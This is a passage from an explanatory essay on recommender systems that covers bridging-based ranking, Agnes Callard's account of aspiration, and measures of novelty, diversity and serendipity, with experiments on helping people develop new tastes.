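Average daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. These overall figures probably don't describe all five methods, because they nearly match those for the two Uprank methods alone, and the five separate effects on X average a rise of only 0.13 minutes. Still, the increases on X suggest that a less hostile feed need not reduce the time people spend on a platform.

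Diverse Approval is the only one of the five that ranked posts by approval across groups, and its results are the least encouraging. It had no clear effect on polarization, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as those of the two most successful methods. It also cut the time people spent on X by about a sixth. But it may not have been a fair test of the idea, because it used a language model instead of people's real reactions to estimate how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. A post qualified if it scored at least 3 on a scale of 1 to 5 for both parties. The researchers didn't systematically check these scores against real people's opinions.

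The study compares its result with a ten-day experiment on X in which Piccardi and colleagues lowered the ranking of polarizing posts and reduced polarization by the equivalent of 2.1 points on the thermometer. The two results are similar in size. For comparison, polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 points a year over the long term. The X experiment was much shorter and covered one platform, while the Challenge shows that a small effect can appear in surveys taken months after the change. Both studies found a reduction in polarization when they made hostile posts less prominent. Uprank Bridging, which only promoted constructive posts, had no clear effect, though its result was not statistically distinguishable from that of the version that also lowered toxic posts. The evidence for reducing hostility is therefore somewhat better than the evidence for rewarding approval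 across groups.

Neither experiment could show how writers would respond if a whole platform changed its ranking. The Challenge's researchers expect larger benefits in that case, because politicians and journalists would have a reason to write more constructively. Ovadya and Thorburn raise the possibility of "bridging-bait", posts that exploit bridging-based ranking the way clickbait exploits engagement-based ranking.

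### Which division to bridge

A bridging algorithm relies on an estimate of who usually disagrees with whom, and people disagree along many lines. Community Notes places everyone on a single line. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) tested whether one line was enough by refitting the basic model to 212.9 million ratings with two viewpoint numbers for each rater and note. One line corresponded to left and right, and they interpret the other as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Adding the second line improved predictions of ratings that weren't used to fit the model, while a third added little.

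Two conservatives may disagree about whether to trust health agencies but both find a note about vaccines helpful. Their agreement crosses a real divide, but X's model places them close together and so doesn't count it as bridging. Andreou and Sirivianos studied notes that had many ratings and barely divided raters politically. X had published 71.5% of those that also divided raters little along a second line of disagreement, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most along it.

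That gap doesn't show that X was wrong to reject the other notes. Their note terms were also low in the two-line model, and some may have been less helpful. A second line would show that people at one end of it supported the notes, but X would still have to decide whether that support should count.

X uses one line to avoid reading too much into limited data, and expects to add more as the data grow. More lines would answer part of the objection but wouldn't settle which divisions matter. Ovadya and Thorburn leave open how to tell a deep political divide from a harmless one, such as the one between librarians and people who like fishing. They also accept that bridging one divide may deepen another, and that many people think some divides should not be bridged.

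However raters are divided, bridging-based ranking also needs enough of them on each side. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X publishes 7.8% of notes written in Greek, against 10.9% worldwide. When they compared notes with similar numbers of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%, so a shortage of raters appears to explain the gap. Posts about an obscure craft could also have too few raters.

### Cat videos and silence

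A ranking that rewards broad approval might fill feeds with cat videos, because nearly everyone likes them. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that promoting puppy videos would raise a platform's bridging score without improving political discussion. They suggest combining diverse approval with signals that reward depth. Diverse Approval addressed the problem differently in the Challenge, by replacing political posts only with other political posts.

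Bridging-based ranking still rewards caution when its subject is restricted. Accurate and well-sourced notes about politically charged events often go unpublished, according to ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation. A true statement that one side dislikes can fail to win approval from both sides, just as a partisan jibe can. The ranking can also favour a falsehood or prejudice that both sides share. In response, Ovadya and Thorburn propose limiting the kinds of agreement a system rewards, so somebody has to judge the content as well as count who approves.

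### A public good or a personal one

Even a perfect bridging system would serve a goal its users may not have chosen. Joan might benefit from having less hostile neighbours, but she didn't ask her feed to reduce polarization, and doing so wouldn't teach her to draw. In the Challenge, people reported slightly worse experiences and no improvement in their own well-being.

Ovadya and Thorburn compare the problem to an externality, the economist's term for a harm that falls on people outside a transaction. A furious post can satisfy its author and like-minded readers, while the resulting hostility affects everyone. Ranking by users' stated preferences may not correct this, since in Milli's audit it made timelines less partisan mainly by removing posts from political opponents. Bridging posts benefit users jointly, but few users would seek them out, so a platform that favours them would in effect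 be subsidising them. Ovadya and Thorburn also point out that every ranking influences people, so a platform that rejects bridging still influences its users.

These are good reasons for a society to want bridging, but they don't show that it serves anyone's aspirations. It could for a person who wants to understand her political opponents better. She could choose a bridging feed, much as someone else might ask for drawing lessons.

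For other aspirations, bridging could get in the way. Suppose a platform ranked drawing videos by whether both beginners and experienced artists approve of them. Artists might rate a lesson on shading cubes highly while beginners found it dull. The formula would attribute much of the artists' approval to their viewpoint and give the lesson a low score. It would rank the lesson below a time-lapse of a finished portrait, which both groups enjoy but learn nothing from. Approval across groups may still be useful evidence of worth in other cases, but here the disagreement is informative, because the artists can see a value in the exercise that Joan would have to practise for months to appreciate.

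## Aspiration and what it asks of a recommender

Joan can't yet see what the artists see in the shading exercise, so it is hard to say what reason she has to do it. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, tries to explain how people in this position can rationally work toward caring about something they don't yet care about.

### The music student

Callard's main example is a student in a music appreciation class who doesn't much enjoy classical music but hopes to come to love it. Callard contrasts her with a classmate who only wants a good grade (Katsafanas 2019, *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*). The first student wants a good grade too, but she would refuse any shortcut that raised her grade without teaching her to appreciate music. She still has to push herself with tricks that someone who already valued music wouldn't need, such as promising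 herself chocolate if she listens a little longer or imagining herself walking into a concert hall as a music lover.

Callard described the difficulty as a paradox in an interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Agnes Callard on the Theory of Everything (Ep. 38)* (2018). If the student says she is taking the class for the value of music, she cites something she can't yet appreciate, which is why she needs the class. If she cites only what she already cares about, such as her grade, she sounds like her classmate. By this reasoning, nobody would have a reason to take up a new interest, yet people do it all the time without seeming irrational.

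Callard's solution is the *proleptic reason*, which she introduced in an earlier paper, *Proleptic Reasons* (2016). It is a reason to act that rests on a value the person only partly grasps so far, and it has two "faces". The distal face is the value of music as the student will understand it if she succeeds, and she sounds a little hollow when she cites it now. The proximate face is what already appeals to her, which might include being in class with people she admires or picturing herself leading a more cultured life.

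Callard counts these as one reason with two faces because she thinks neither describes the student correctly by itself. If the student cited only the music, she would be claiming a love she doesn't have, while citing only the grade would make her no different from her classmate. If she cited both as separate reasons, she would be describing a music lover who has strangely enrolled in a class for beginners. In Joan's case, her friend's sketchbook belongs to the proximate face, and the pleasure a practised draughtsman takes in a line belongs to the distal one.

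Aspiration differs from ambition, which is Callard's word for pursuing something one already values, often on a large scale. Someone who studies medicine for a stable career is ambitious, and so is Joan if she learns to draw only to earn money from portraits. Callard also came to believe that people can aspire only to things that are in fact good. When she tried to describe an aspiring gangster, she found that every version fit an ambitious one equally well. This condition is disputed, and a designer who accepted it would have to judge which pursuits are worthwhile.

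### A decision or a long effort

Other philosophers had approached changes of value through single, momentous choices. Edna Ullmann-Margalit wrote about "big decisions" and L. A. Paul about "transformative experiences", such as having a child. Such an experience can change what a person values, and the person can't fully know beforehand what it will be like. According to a review of Callard's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, both accounts still assume a simple decision to be changed, after which the change unfolds by itself.

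Callard thinks the change begins well before any such decision. Someone considering parenthood may have babysat, read about children and talked to parents. By the time she decides, a parent's preferences are already partly hers.

The effort also has to continue after the student enrolls in a class, because enrolling doesn't make her love music. She has to keep listening, even on evenings when she would rather see a film. Callard distinguishes this from acting on oneself to produce a change, as a smoker does by taking a drug that reduces the craving for cigarettes. The smoker chooses to take the drug, but the drug then produces the change. An aspirant changes through her own continued effort, which is also how she learns what the value is.

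### Does the student need a special reason?

In *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, Wolfson (2024) thinks Callard has noticed something real but described it wrongly. His main complaint is that her student never seems to want to listen to music. Callard says the student has a partial grasp of music's value, but also that an aspirant "must act in ignorance of what she is doing". Wolfson argues that this second claim eliminates the partial grasp, leaving the student with a present reason, concerning grades or chocolate, and a placeholder for a reason she will have later.

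He describes the student in two other ways. In the first, she has heard a piece that moved or baffled her, or has read a critic who evidently heard more in it than she did, and she takes the class to find out what she is missing. She can give this reason if asked, and can remind herself of what attracted her when her interest flags. In the second, which Wolfson considers closer to Callard's text, she believes that music is valuable and feels guilty for not enjoying it. Her motive is dissatisfaction with herself. In both versions she already has a motive for taking the class, so she doesn't need a proleptic reason.

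Katsafanas reaches a similar conclusion from his experience of running. He hated it at first but liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge. Running became easier, and he began to enjoy parts of it that he hadn't noticed before, such as his control over his fatigue. He had enough ordinary reasons to run at every stage, although they changed. He adds that people rarely understand their goals completely, so an incomplete understanding doesn't call for a new kind of reason.

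These objections refute the claim that aspiration requires a special kind of reason. Curiosity, admiration and dissatisfaction can all lead a person to enrol in a class, and hoping to get more from it than she can yet describe is a good reason to enrol. But the student still regards her present taste as something to improve, which is what matters most for a recommender. Wolfson's curious student does this too, since she suspects that other people hear things she can't.

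Callard gives the example of two women, Anne and Sue, who enjoy music equally. Sue is satisfied with that, while Anne wants to appreciate music more. Wolfson says Anne's dissatisfaction is an ordinary motive, and he may well be right. Either way, a system that predicted both women's enjoyment perfectly would recommend them the same music, although only Anne has a reason to take a music appreciation class.

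The dispute also affects how to interpret boredom. Callard expects an aspirant to struggle to stay interested, so early boredom is little evidence of whether she should continue. Wolfson expects her to have some real interest to return to, and he thinks a student who can't find any may reasonably conclude that music isn't for her. He has abandoned projects of his own when he realised he didn't care about them. Callard accepts that telling an aspirant to give up can eventually be appropriate, so the two differ mainly over how soon. By Wolfson's test, Joan has a reason to stop drawing if she has never enjoyed a minute of it, but not just because she has had her first dull evening.

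### Wanting to want something

Anne wants to want music more than she does. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this kind of meta-preference a *second-order desire*. A first-order desire is a desire for something, such as a cigarette. Frankfurt's best-known example is the unwilling addict, who wants the drug and wishes he didn't, but can't stop himself from taking it.

Brown builds an account of authenticity on this distinction. One part is "volitional alignment", which means acting on desires that one endorses on reflection. Another is self-understanding, or knowing what those desires are. He imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents but would rather be a painter. She lacks volitional alignment as long as she stays in law. She may also lack self-understanding until a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer.

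Brown argues that recommenders frustrate second-order desires by design, since behaviour is a poor guide to them. He cites an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set limits on their screen time that they couldn't easily override. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

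This is good evidence that many people use their phones more than they would like, but it doesn't show what they wanted to do with the 22 minutes. Brown's phrase "by design" also fits a feed ranked purely on behaviour better than it fits Facebook's Reels, whose ranking now includes predicted survey answers.

A designer who knew people's second-order desires could still act on them too crudely. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018) describes a fictional meeting at a technology company about users who wish they read more poetry but keep watching cat videos. One character proposes replacing the videos with poetry. The proposal doesn't specify which poems, and someone who has never enjoyed poetry can't say which ones to show. Joan's wish to like drawing is just as vague.

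### Learning about oneself from a feed

Brown is more hopeful about self-understanding. He cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". The recommendations led her to ask a question about herself, which she then answered. Brown thinks this differs from deferring to a machine, as a man would if his only reason for believing he was angry was that his wristband had detected anger in his voice.

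A feed can also mislead people about themselves. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed is full of posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative and starts to avoid her relatives, although the system was responding mainly to her neighbourhood. Brown wants recommenders to explain what "users like you" means, especially whether those users are similar in behaviour or in location. He acknowledges that engineers cannot yet explain the most complex systems this way. His argument rests on one real case and a few invented ones, so it shows that feeds can prompt self-discovery but not how often they do.

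Giving users more control could prevent such discoveries. If House had needed to request every playlist, she would probably never have requested a sapphic one. Brown suggests that a platform could instead tell people what it has noticed and ask whether they want more of it. It might tell Joan that she often pauses on close-ups of artists' hands, and ask if she would like to see how beginners learn to draw. Wolfson complains that Callard says too little about how aspirations begin, and a question like this could be one way they do.

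### What a recommender would need

The four requirements below are inferred from the philosophy of Callard, Wolfson and Frankfurt, who were not writing about recommenders. These requirements describe what a recommender would need if their accounts of aspiration are broadly right, not what has been found to work.

First, the recommender would have to accept a vague target and let the person revise it. Joan should be able to ask for help finding out what people get from drawing, without naming a style or level. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, studied a simpler version of this problem in shopping. They distinguish features people can state a preference about when asked, such as price, from features they can judge only after seeing examples or hearing an explanation. They asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater, and all of them needed an example or explanation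 for at least one feature. People could then state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation, though even tentative answers counted.

Saracay and colleagues also tested five language models as shopping assistants for simulated customers who started out with few formed preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when given the customer's full preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to help the customer form them over five turns of conversation. None of the five models exceeded 56% in the conversational test. Newer models may do better, but the test still assumes that each customer has one right item from the beginning and never changes her mind about a feature. Joan doesn't start with an ideal way of drawing, because what she wants from drawing will depend partly on what she learns to do.

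Second, the recommender must tolerate early boredom and mixed motives. In the first few weeks, a skipped drawing lesson should count for less than a skipped gossip clip, because Joan expected some of the lessons to be dull. It also shouldn't matter if she watches partly to impress her friend. Callard's contrast between the two music students suggests which incentives are suitable. A reminder to finish a page of cubes is suitable, but a badge for opening the app every day resembles the shortcut that the good student would refuse, because it rewards Joan whether or not she draws. Wolfson thinks a good teacher would also provide steps that the student can increasingly understand, which should reduce the boredom. The tolerance needs a limit, so the platform might ask Joan after six weeks whether she has enjoyed any of the lessons and wants to go on.

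Third, an aspirant may need contact with teachers and fellow learners. Callard holds that aspirants can't reliably judge their own progress, and that they learn by imitating others and making mistakes. Wolfson replies that this depends on the activity. A student who wants to write ancient Greek needs a tutor to correct her work, while one who only wants to read it can teach herself. He also mentions Paul Pena, a blues musician who taught himself Tuvan throat singing. A recommender should therefore suggest teachers and fellow learners without insisting on them. Joan may not see why her cubes look flat, and her viewing history alone won't reveal the reason to a platform, but the platform could direct her to a local class where someone would look at her page.

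Other people are also a check on the feed. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) argues that AI systems now influence what people find desirable, much as books and films do, but in more intimate settings and with less public scrutiny. If Joan's feed presented photographic realism as the only good kind of drawing, a teacher or another student could disagree.

Finally, the recommender would have to leave the work to the person. Callard thinks nobody can aspire to something without knowing it. If a feed gradually gave Joan a taste for drawing videos without her noticing, she would not have aspired to that taste. She has to choose the exercise, do it and judge whether it is helping. Most of this happens on paper, so a feed that always had another lesson ready would compete with the drawing it was meant to encourage.

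### Why ideal preferences are not enough

A model of Joan's ideal preferences would meet some of these requirements. It would rank drawing above gossip even if she rarely clicked on drawing. It would also allow for some boredom, since the people in Khambatta's experiment enjoyed their ideal articles less but felt better off for reading them. But the model would have difficulty choosing among drawing videos.

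In this invented example, Joan uses a 100-point scale to rate how much she would ideally like to watch each of two videos. She rates them in January and again in April, after practising most days.

| Video | January | April |
|---|---|---|
| Time-lapse of a finished portrait | 80 | 35 |
| Lesson on shading cubes | 40 | 85 |

In January the model recommends the time-lapse. New ratings in April would correct the model, but only if Joan has spent the winter practising, and its recommendations did nothing to help her start. If she watches time-lapses until April instead, she may rate them as highly as before, and the model will appear to have been right.

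Updating the model more often doesn't solve this. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that an AI assistant that anchors people to their present values may prevent experiences that would help them grow, and proposes rapid updates as a remedy. Rapid updates would help the model follow Joan's values after they changed, but they could do harm before then, because three dull evenings in January might lower her rating of the cubes from 40 to 20.

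The same paper cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that a rational choice should give some weight to the values of a person's past and future selves as well as her present one. If we leave out Joan's past and give her April ratings weight w and her January ratings weight 1 − w, the cubes score 40 + 45w and the time-lapse scores 80 − 45w. The cubes come first if w is above about 0.44. With equal weights, the cubes score 62.5 and the time-lapse scores 57.5.

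In January, a platform could estimate Joan's April ratings from those of people who resembled her and then practised. Brown, drawing on Pettigrew, defends this kind of reasoning for larger choices. Someone deciding whether to have a child may reasonably ask how similar people have found parenthood. The estimate for drawing would probably be too favourable, though, because people who gave up in February are less likely to rate anything in April.

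Joan will also value the cubes in April only if she practises, and otherwise she will still prefer the time-lapse. A formula can't average in her future preferences until somebody decides which future to count, and that is the choice Joan is facing. The platform could tell her how people who practised came to regard the exercise and how many gave up, then let her decide whether to try it.

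## Ranking for novelty, serendipity and diversity

A feed that ranks by predicted engagement may never show Joan a drawing exercise, and she can't decide whether to try one she hasn't come across. Researchers try to offset this by rewarding recommenders for qualities besides accurate prediction, usually novelty, diversity and serendipity.

### Three formulas

Novelty is how unfamiliar an item is. Platforms rarely know what people have come across elsewhere, so researchers commonly measure rarity instead. A standard formula is

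novelty = log₂(1/p)

where p is the share of users who have interacted with the item. A video that one user in eight has watched scores 3, and a video that one in 1,024 has watched scores 10. An obscure gossip clip therefore counts as more novel than a famous drawing course, even if Joan has never heard of the course.

Diversity is a property of a whole list. The usual measure is the average dissimilarity between its items:

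diversity = average of [1 − sim(i, j)] over all pairs of items

where sim(i, j) is the similarity of two items, from 0 to 1.

Serendipity is an unsought encounter with an item that proves surprising and rewarding. Binst and Smets (2026), in *The Serendiptionnaire*, describe several ways to calculate it. One of the most widely used compares the list with the output of a primitive recommender, often one that simply suggests whatever is popular:

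serendipity = useful items the primitive recommender would not suggest ÷ all items in the list

If Joan likes four videos out of ten, and three of those four are popular hits, the list scores 0.1.

### Re-ranking five videos

A simple algorithm for diversifying a list is maximal marginal relevance, which fills the list one place at a time. At each step it picks the item with the highest

score = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the most similar item already chosen

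Setting λ to 1 keeps the original order, and lower values favour variety. In this invented example, λ is 0.5. Two clips about the same singer have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.7 to a clip about an actor. A recipe and a drawing lesson have a similarity of 0.2 to each other and 0.1 to each gossip clip.

| Video | Relevance | Old place | Score for 2nd place | Score for 3rd place | Score for 4th place | New place |
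|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer clip A | 0.90 | 1 | – | – | – | 1 |
| Singer clip B | 0.85 | 2 | −0.025 | −0.025 | −0.025 | 5 |
| Actor clip | 0.80 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Recipe | 0.60 | 4 | 0.25 | – | – | 2 |
| Drawing lesson | 0.50 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.15 | – | 3 |

The diversity of the top three rises from 0.23 to 0.87, while their average relevance falls from 0.85 to 0.67. The drawing lesson moves from last place to third, but only because it differs from gossip. The recipe ranks even higher, although Joan doesn't want to cook.

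If the candidates included a second drawing lesson, with the same relevance as the first and a similarity of 0.8 to it, that lesson would score −0.15 once the first was on the list, below every gossip clip. The formula would therefore make it harder for Joan to continue learning to draw, even though it helped her find the first lesson.

### Showing items to learn about them

A recommender gets feedback only on what it shows. If it underestimates Joan's interest in drawing and shows her no lessons, it gets no evidence that could correct the estimate. *Exploration* means showing items the system is unsure about to learn how people respond.

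Thompson sampling is one way to do this. The system keeps a range of plausible values for each item, draws a number at random from each range, and shows the item with the highest draw. Suppose it estimates that Joan has a 30% chance of liking a gossip clip, give or take one percentage point, and a 20% chance of liking a drawing lesson, give or take ten. Ordinary ranking would always choose the clip, but Thompson sampling would choose the lesson about one time in six. Each response narrows the range, so if Joan skips the first few lessons, the system will soon stop offering them. The method is therefore efficient at finding what she already likes but poorly suited to introducing anything that is dull at first.

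Chen, Wang and colleagues at Google argued in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2021) that exploration helps people discover interests as well as improving the system's data. They added it to a recommender in three ways. The first spread recommendations more evenly across the available items. The second multiplied the reward for an item if the user enjoyed it and its topic was absent from her history. The third marked such discoveries in the history given to the model, so that the model could use the new interest in later recommendations.

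The multiplier rewards a surprise only if the user responds well. With a multiplier of 2, a drawing lesson that earned 2 points would count for 4 and beat a gossip clip that earned 3. A lesson that Joan skipped would earn 0 even after doubling. The bonus also ends after the first success, because drawing is then no longer a new topic for her.

In live experiments on a platform with billions of users, Chen and colleagues linked serendipity to casual users becoming core users. The link is a correlation, and people can use a platform more often without acquiring an interest.

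Exploration reduces engagement somewhat at first, while much of its benefit comes later and reaches everyone. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), also at Google, explained in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* why ordinary trials undervalue it. Both groups in a trial choose from the same pool of videos. If exploration in one group uncovers a good new video, the recommender can show it to the other group too, which hides the benefit.

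*PIE* (2023) separated the effect of seeing exploratory items from the effect of the data they produce. Showing people exploratory items without learning from their responses raised the number of strong connections between users and creators by 0.55%. Using the data without showing those people any exploratory items made no clear difference. Doing both raised the number by 3.50%, far more than the two separate effects combined. A likely reason is that the system could follow up when someone responded well to an unfamiliar creator.

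*Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) reports a later live test that varied the page by what a person might have come for, balancing the wish to explore against the wish for something familiar. The platform's measure of user enjoyment rose by 0.09%. Daily active users rose by 0.05%, which would be 50,000 more people a day on a service with 100 million daily users. The gain is worthwhile for a company, but it doesn't show that anyone took up anything new.

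### Chosen and recommended songs on Spotify

Spotify offers a comparison between what people find for themselves and what an algorithm plays them. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, studied over 100 million paying listeners in July 2019. They represented each song as a list of 40 numbers, derived from 850 million playlists, so that songs people often put together had similar numbers. A listener's score is

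score = average of cos(song, centre)

over everything the person played. The centre is the average of those songs, and the cosine is 1 when a song points in the same direction as the centre. A *lower* score therefore means more diverse listening. Someone who played only one kind of song would score close to 1, and someone who divided her time equally between two unrelated songs would score 0.71.

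For the vast majority of listeners, the songs they chose themselves were more diverse than those from recommendations, radio or curated playlists. People whose listening had broadened since July 2018 had also tended to shift toward choosing their own songs. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that neither result shows that algorithms narrow taste. People may turn to a playlist when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they want a change.

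Diverse listeners were also more likely to stay. Among the least active listeners, those with narrow tastes left at a rate 30 percentage points above the overall average, compared with 5 points above for those with broad tastes. But people who love music might both listen widely and keep paying, so Spotify couldn't assume that broadening someone's taste would make them stay.

A one-week randomised trial with 540,000 users of the free version shows why a company might favour similarity anyway. When songs were ranked by similarity to the listener's taste instead of by popularity, people with narrow tastes played 26% more songs and those with broad tastes played 10% more.

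Discovery and diversity also don't always increase together. *The Dynamics of Exploration on Spotify* (Mok, Way and colleagues, 2022) followed 100,000 American listeners for four years. Younger people discovered fewer new tracks than older people, but their listening was more diverse. A jazz lover who plays a hundred unfamiliar jazz records discovers a lot of music without listening more diversely, and a platform that measured only diversity would miss that discovery.

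### Measuring serendipity

Users' reports provide little support for the usual formulas. Binst and Smets cite a 2017 study that compared scores from such formulas with whether users called an item "a pleasant surprise". The correlations were small and mostly not statistically significant.

Some formulas also give high scores to irrelevant recommendations. Vente, Peirsman and colleagues showed this in *SPADE* (2026) by testing five algorithms on five datasets. On a set of news articles, random recommendations were almost never right, but they scored 0.28 on a standard measure of surprise, while the most accurate algorithm scored 0.16.

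Their alternative, SPADE, considers popularity and similarity together. It places every item on a graph, with popularity on one axis and similarity to the user's history on the other. The most predictable items form a boundary, along which no item is beaten on both counts. An item's score is its shortest distance from that boundary. If a film has a popularity of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.2, and the nearest boundary point is at 0.4 and 0.6, the score is

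√[(0.4 − 0.1)² + (0.6 − 0.2)²] = 0.5

Only correct recommendations count, meaning items the user chose in data hidden from the algorithm. On the news articles, random lists therefore fell to 0.004, compared with 0.23 for the most accurate algorithm.

SPADE fixes the problem of random lists, but its results so far add little to ordinary accuracy. On all five datasets, it ranks the five algorithms in the same order as accuracy does. It also gives credit for predicting discoveries that people made without the algorithm's help. In the paper's main example, an obscure science fiction film counts as serendipitous for someone who mostly watched dramas and thrillers. Science fiction already made up 9% of that person's viewing, and the data don't show whether the film led them to watch more of it.

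Interviews can reveal things that usage logs don't show. For *What Is Serendipity?*, Binst, Michiels and Smets (2025) interviewed 17 people in Belgium about valuable discoveries they had made through recommendations. They concluded that a serendipitous encounter feels *fortuitous*, *refreshing* and *enriching*. Each quality can take several forms. A refreshing item might be new to the person, unlike their usual choices, or a reminder of something they used to love. One man enjoyed it when Spotify's Discover Weekly playlist included songs he hadn't heard for years. Spotify's logs would have recorded those songs as new because he had never played them there.

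The Serendiptionnaire turns this account into a questionnaire. Binst and Smets tested the wording in 27 interviews, with people who had just used services such as TikTok, YouTube and Spotify. Respondents rate statements such as "I encountered something that sparked my interest" on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The highest rating on each scale counts, and "somewhat agree" is enough to pass. *Taste-broadening serendipity* requires three passes:

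taste-broadening = fortuitous AND unusual AND intriguing

Joan would pass if she came across a drawing lesson by chance, found it different from her usual videos, and felt curious. All three answers must be about the same video or session. Otherwise, she could answer "unusual" because of a strange advertisement and "intriguing" because of a gossip clip.

The interviews checked whether people understood the questions, not whether their answers predict anything. One respondent pointed out that he might realise only later whether a post had inspired him. Researchers also increasingly use language models to judge serendipity, and Binst and Smets suggest testing those judgements against the questionnaire.

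### Recommendations beside another task

*RecField* (Oku, 2026) tested whether recommendations could help people while they were doing something else. In Japan, 57 people spent about ten minutes arranging films into collections on a digital canvas. For about half of them, the program also suggested films that shared features with a collection, such as a director, composer or genre. Participants then rated up to five of the films they had marked as favourites.

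| Statement, rated from 1 to 5 | With recommendations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| The system made me want to watch this film (again) | 4.02 | 3.61 |
| Discovering this film broadened my preferences | 3.16 | 2.61 |
| I would not normally discover this type of film on my own | 2.07 | 1.80 |

The first two differences were statistically significant, but those in novelty and unexpectedness were not. Only 15 of the 108 films the group with recommendations rated came directly from the suggestions. The other 93 showed much the same advantage, so Oku suggests that seeing related films prompted people to search further and to reconsider films they already knew.

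That would be encouraging, since the participants would have done much of the exploring themselves. But the analysis treated several ratings from one person as independent, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. The first statement was also about what "the system" had made people want to watch, which is a better fit for a program that recommends films than for one that doesn't. Nobody checked whether participants watched the films or whether their tastes had changed weeks later.

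### What followed the first encounter

The interviews by Binst and colleagues include a few cases in which a recommendation led to a lasting interest. One man discovered a song by a new wave band from Belarus and used Spotify's song radio to find similar music. He and his friends got into the genre, started going to new wave parties, and now attend a festival in The Hague every year. Another rediscovered Taylor Swift through a TikTok trend, then collected her records and travelled to a concert.

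The interviewers had asked for examples of valuable discoveries, so these cases don't show how common such outcomes are. Many participants struggled to recall any recommendation that had improved their lives. In the first case, the man needed more of the same kind of music after the surprise, as well as friends to share it with. A diversity formula would have given the list a lower score for including a second and third new wave song.

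More of the same can also discourage people if it is too difficult. A woman who knits told the interviewers that Instagram posts sometimes made her think "oh no, that's too hard", wonder how anyone had the time, and feel less connected to knitting. Novelty, diversity and serendipity scores don't measure difficulty, so a pattern she could manage might score the same as one that would put her off.

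## Experiments in developing a new taste

Most of the discoveries people described in those interviews happened by accident, but some researchers want recommenders to help people develop new tastes on purpose. In 2016 Bart Knijnenburg, Saadhika Sivakumar and Daricia Wilkinson proposed recommenders for *self-actualization*, a term from psychology for fulfilling one's potential. Such a system would help people make their own decisions. The researchers' aim, quoted in *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)* (Jannach, Said and colleagues, 2024), was to "support users in developing, exploring, and understanding their own unique tastes and preferences".

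Researchers have hardly tested the proposal as a whole. Jannach and colleagues point to one outline of an experiment and one user study. The outline, *Testing a Recommender System for Self-Actualization*, reports no results. The user study, *Reading News with a Purpose* by Sullivan, Bountouridis and colleagues, examined news readers who had one of two goals, "Broaden Horizons" or "Discover the Unexplored". The goals influenced what people intended to read, but this doesn't show that they acquired a new taste.

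Other experiments have tested parts of the idea, mostly with music. They measured different things, so it helps to separate four outcomes. A person can *try* something, *tolerate* more of it, *like* it, or *seek it out* unprompted. Joan might try a drawing lesson because it came first in her feed, sit through ten more without minding, and still never look for one herself. Seeking something out is the best evidence of a new taste and the hardest to measure.

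### Getting people to try something

A *nudge* steers people's choices by changing how options appear, without taking any away. Early in 2022, researchers tried nudges on 1,064 users of a Brazilian book site. The readers named their favourite genres in an app and then saw 24 books, half of them from genres they hadn't named. One group also saw a message beside every book outside their favourite genres, such as "90% liked this book" or "Recommended by Stephen King". The messages relied on people's tendency to follow others when unsure what to choose.

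In the nudged group, about 36% of the books people added to their reading lists came from genres they had not named, compared with 30% in the other group. Nudged readers also opened more book descriptions and spent 5.5 minutes choosing instead of 4.2. But afterwards they were slightly less satisfied with their choices and the app, and slightly less inclined to use it again or read the books they had picked. Average answers to all four questions stayed above four out of five.

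These readers had just told the app what they liked and hadn't asked for anything else. That may be why the nudged group was less clear about why the app had recommended particular books. One type of message included a made-up count of people who had favourited the book that day, so false information may account for part of the effect. Adding a book takes only one tap, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone read the books. The nudged readers had a weaker intention to read them, which suggests that the nudges changed their lists more than their reading.

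*Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior* (Liang and Willemsen, 2022) followed Spotify listeners for six weeks. Each person picked a genre they were curious about, most often classical, from a list that put the genres furthest from their taste at the top. In an earlier experiment, this order had led people to choose more distant genres. Of the 338 people who completed the first two sessions, 251 completed all four. The later results come from the more committed listeners, partly because the researchers didn't invite back several people who had barely used the tool.

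Everyone received a playlist from their chosen genre. The tool picked tracks by the formula

score = w × match with the listener's taste + (1 − w) × match with typical tracks of the genre

Each person started with a w of either 0.8 (personalised) or 0.2 (typical), assigned at random. For a folk fan who chose classical, 0.8 would favour classical pieces with the energy and mood of her folk songs, while 0.2 would favour pieces typical of classical music. From the second session on, people could change w with a slider. After a week, those who had started with a typical playlist set w about 0.08 lower than those who had started with a personalised one, but the difference faded in later sessions.

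The listeners also played the music less often as the weeks passed. In the first round, 86% said they had played their playlist more than once, compared with 55% in the third. Their satisfaction stayed about the same, even though they could adjust the later playlists. They seem to have tolerated the new genre but showed little sign of growing fonder of it.

### Does familiarity lead to liking?

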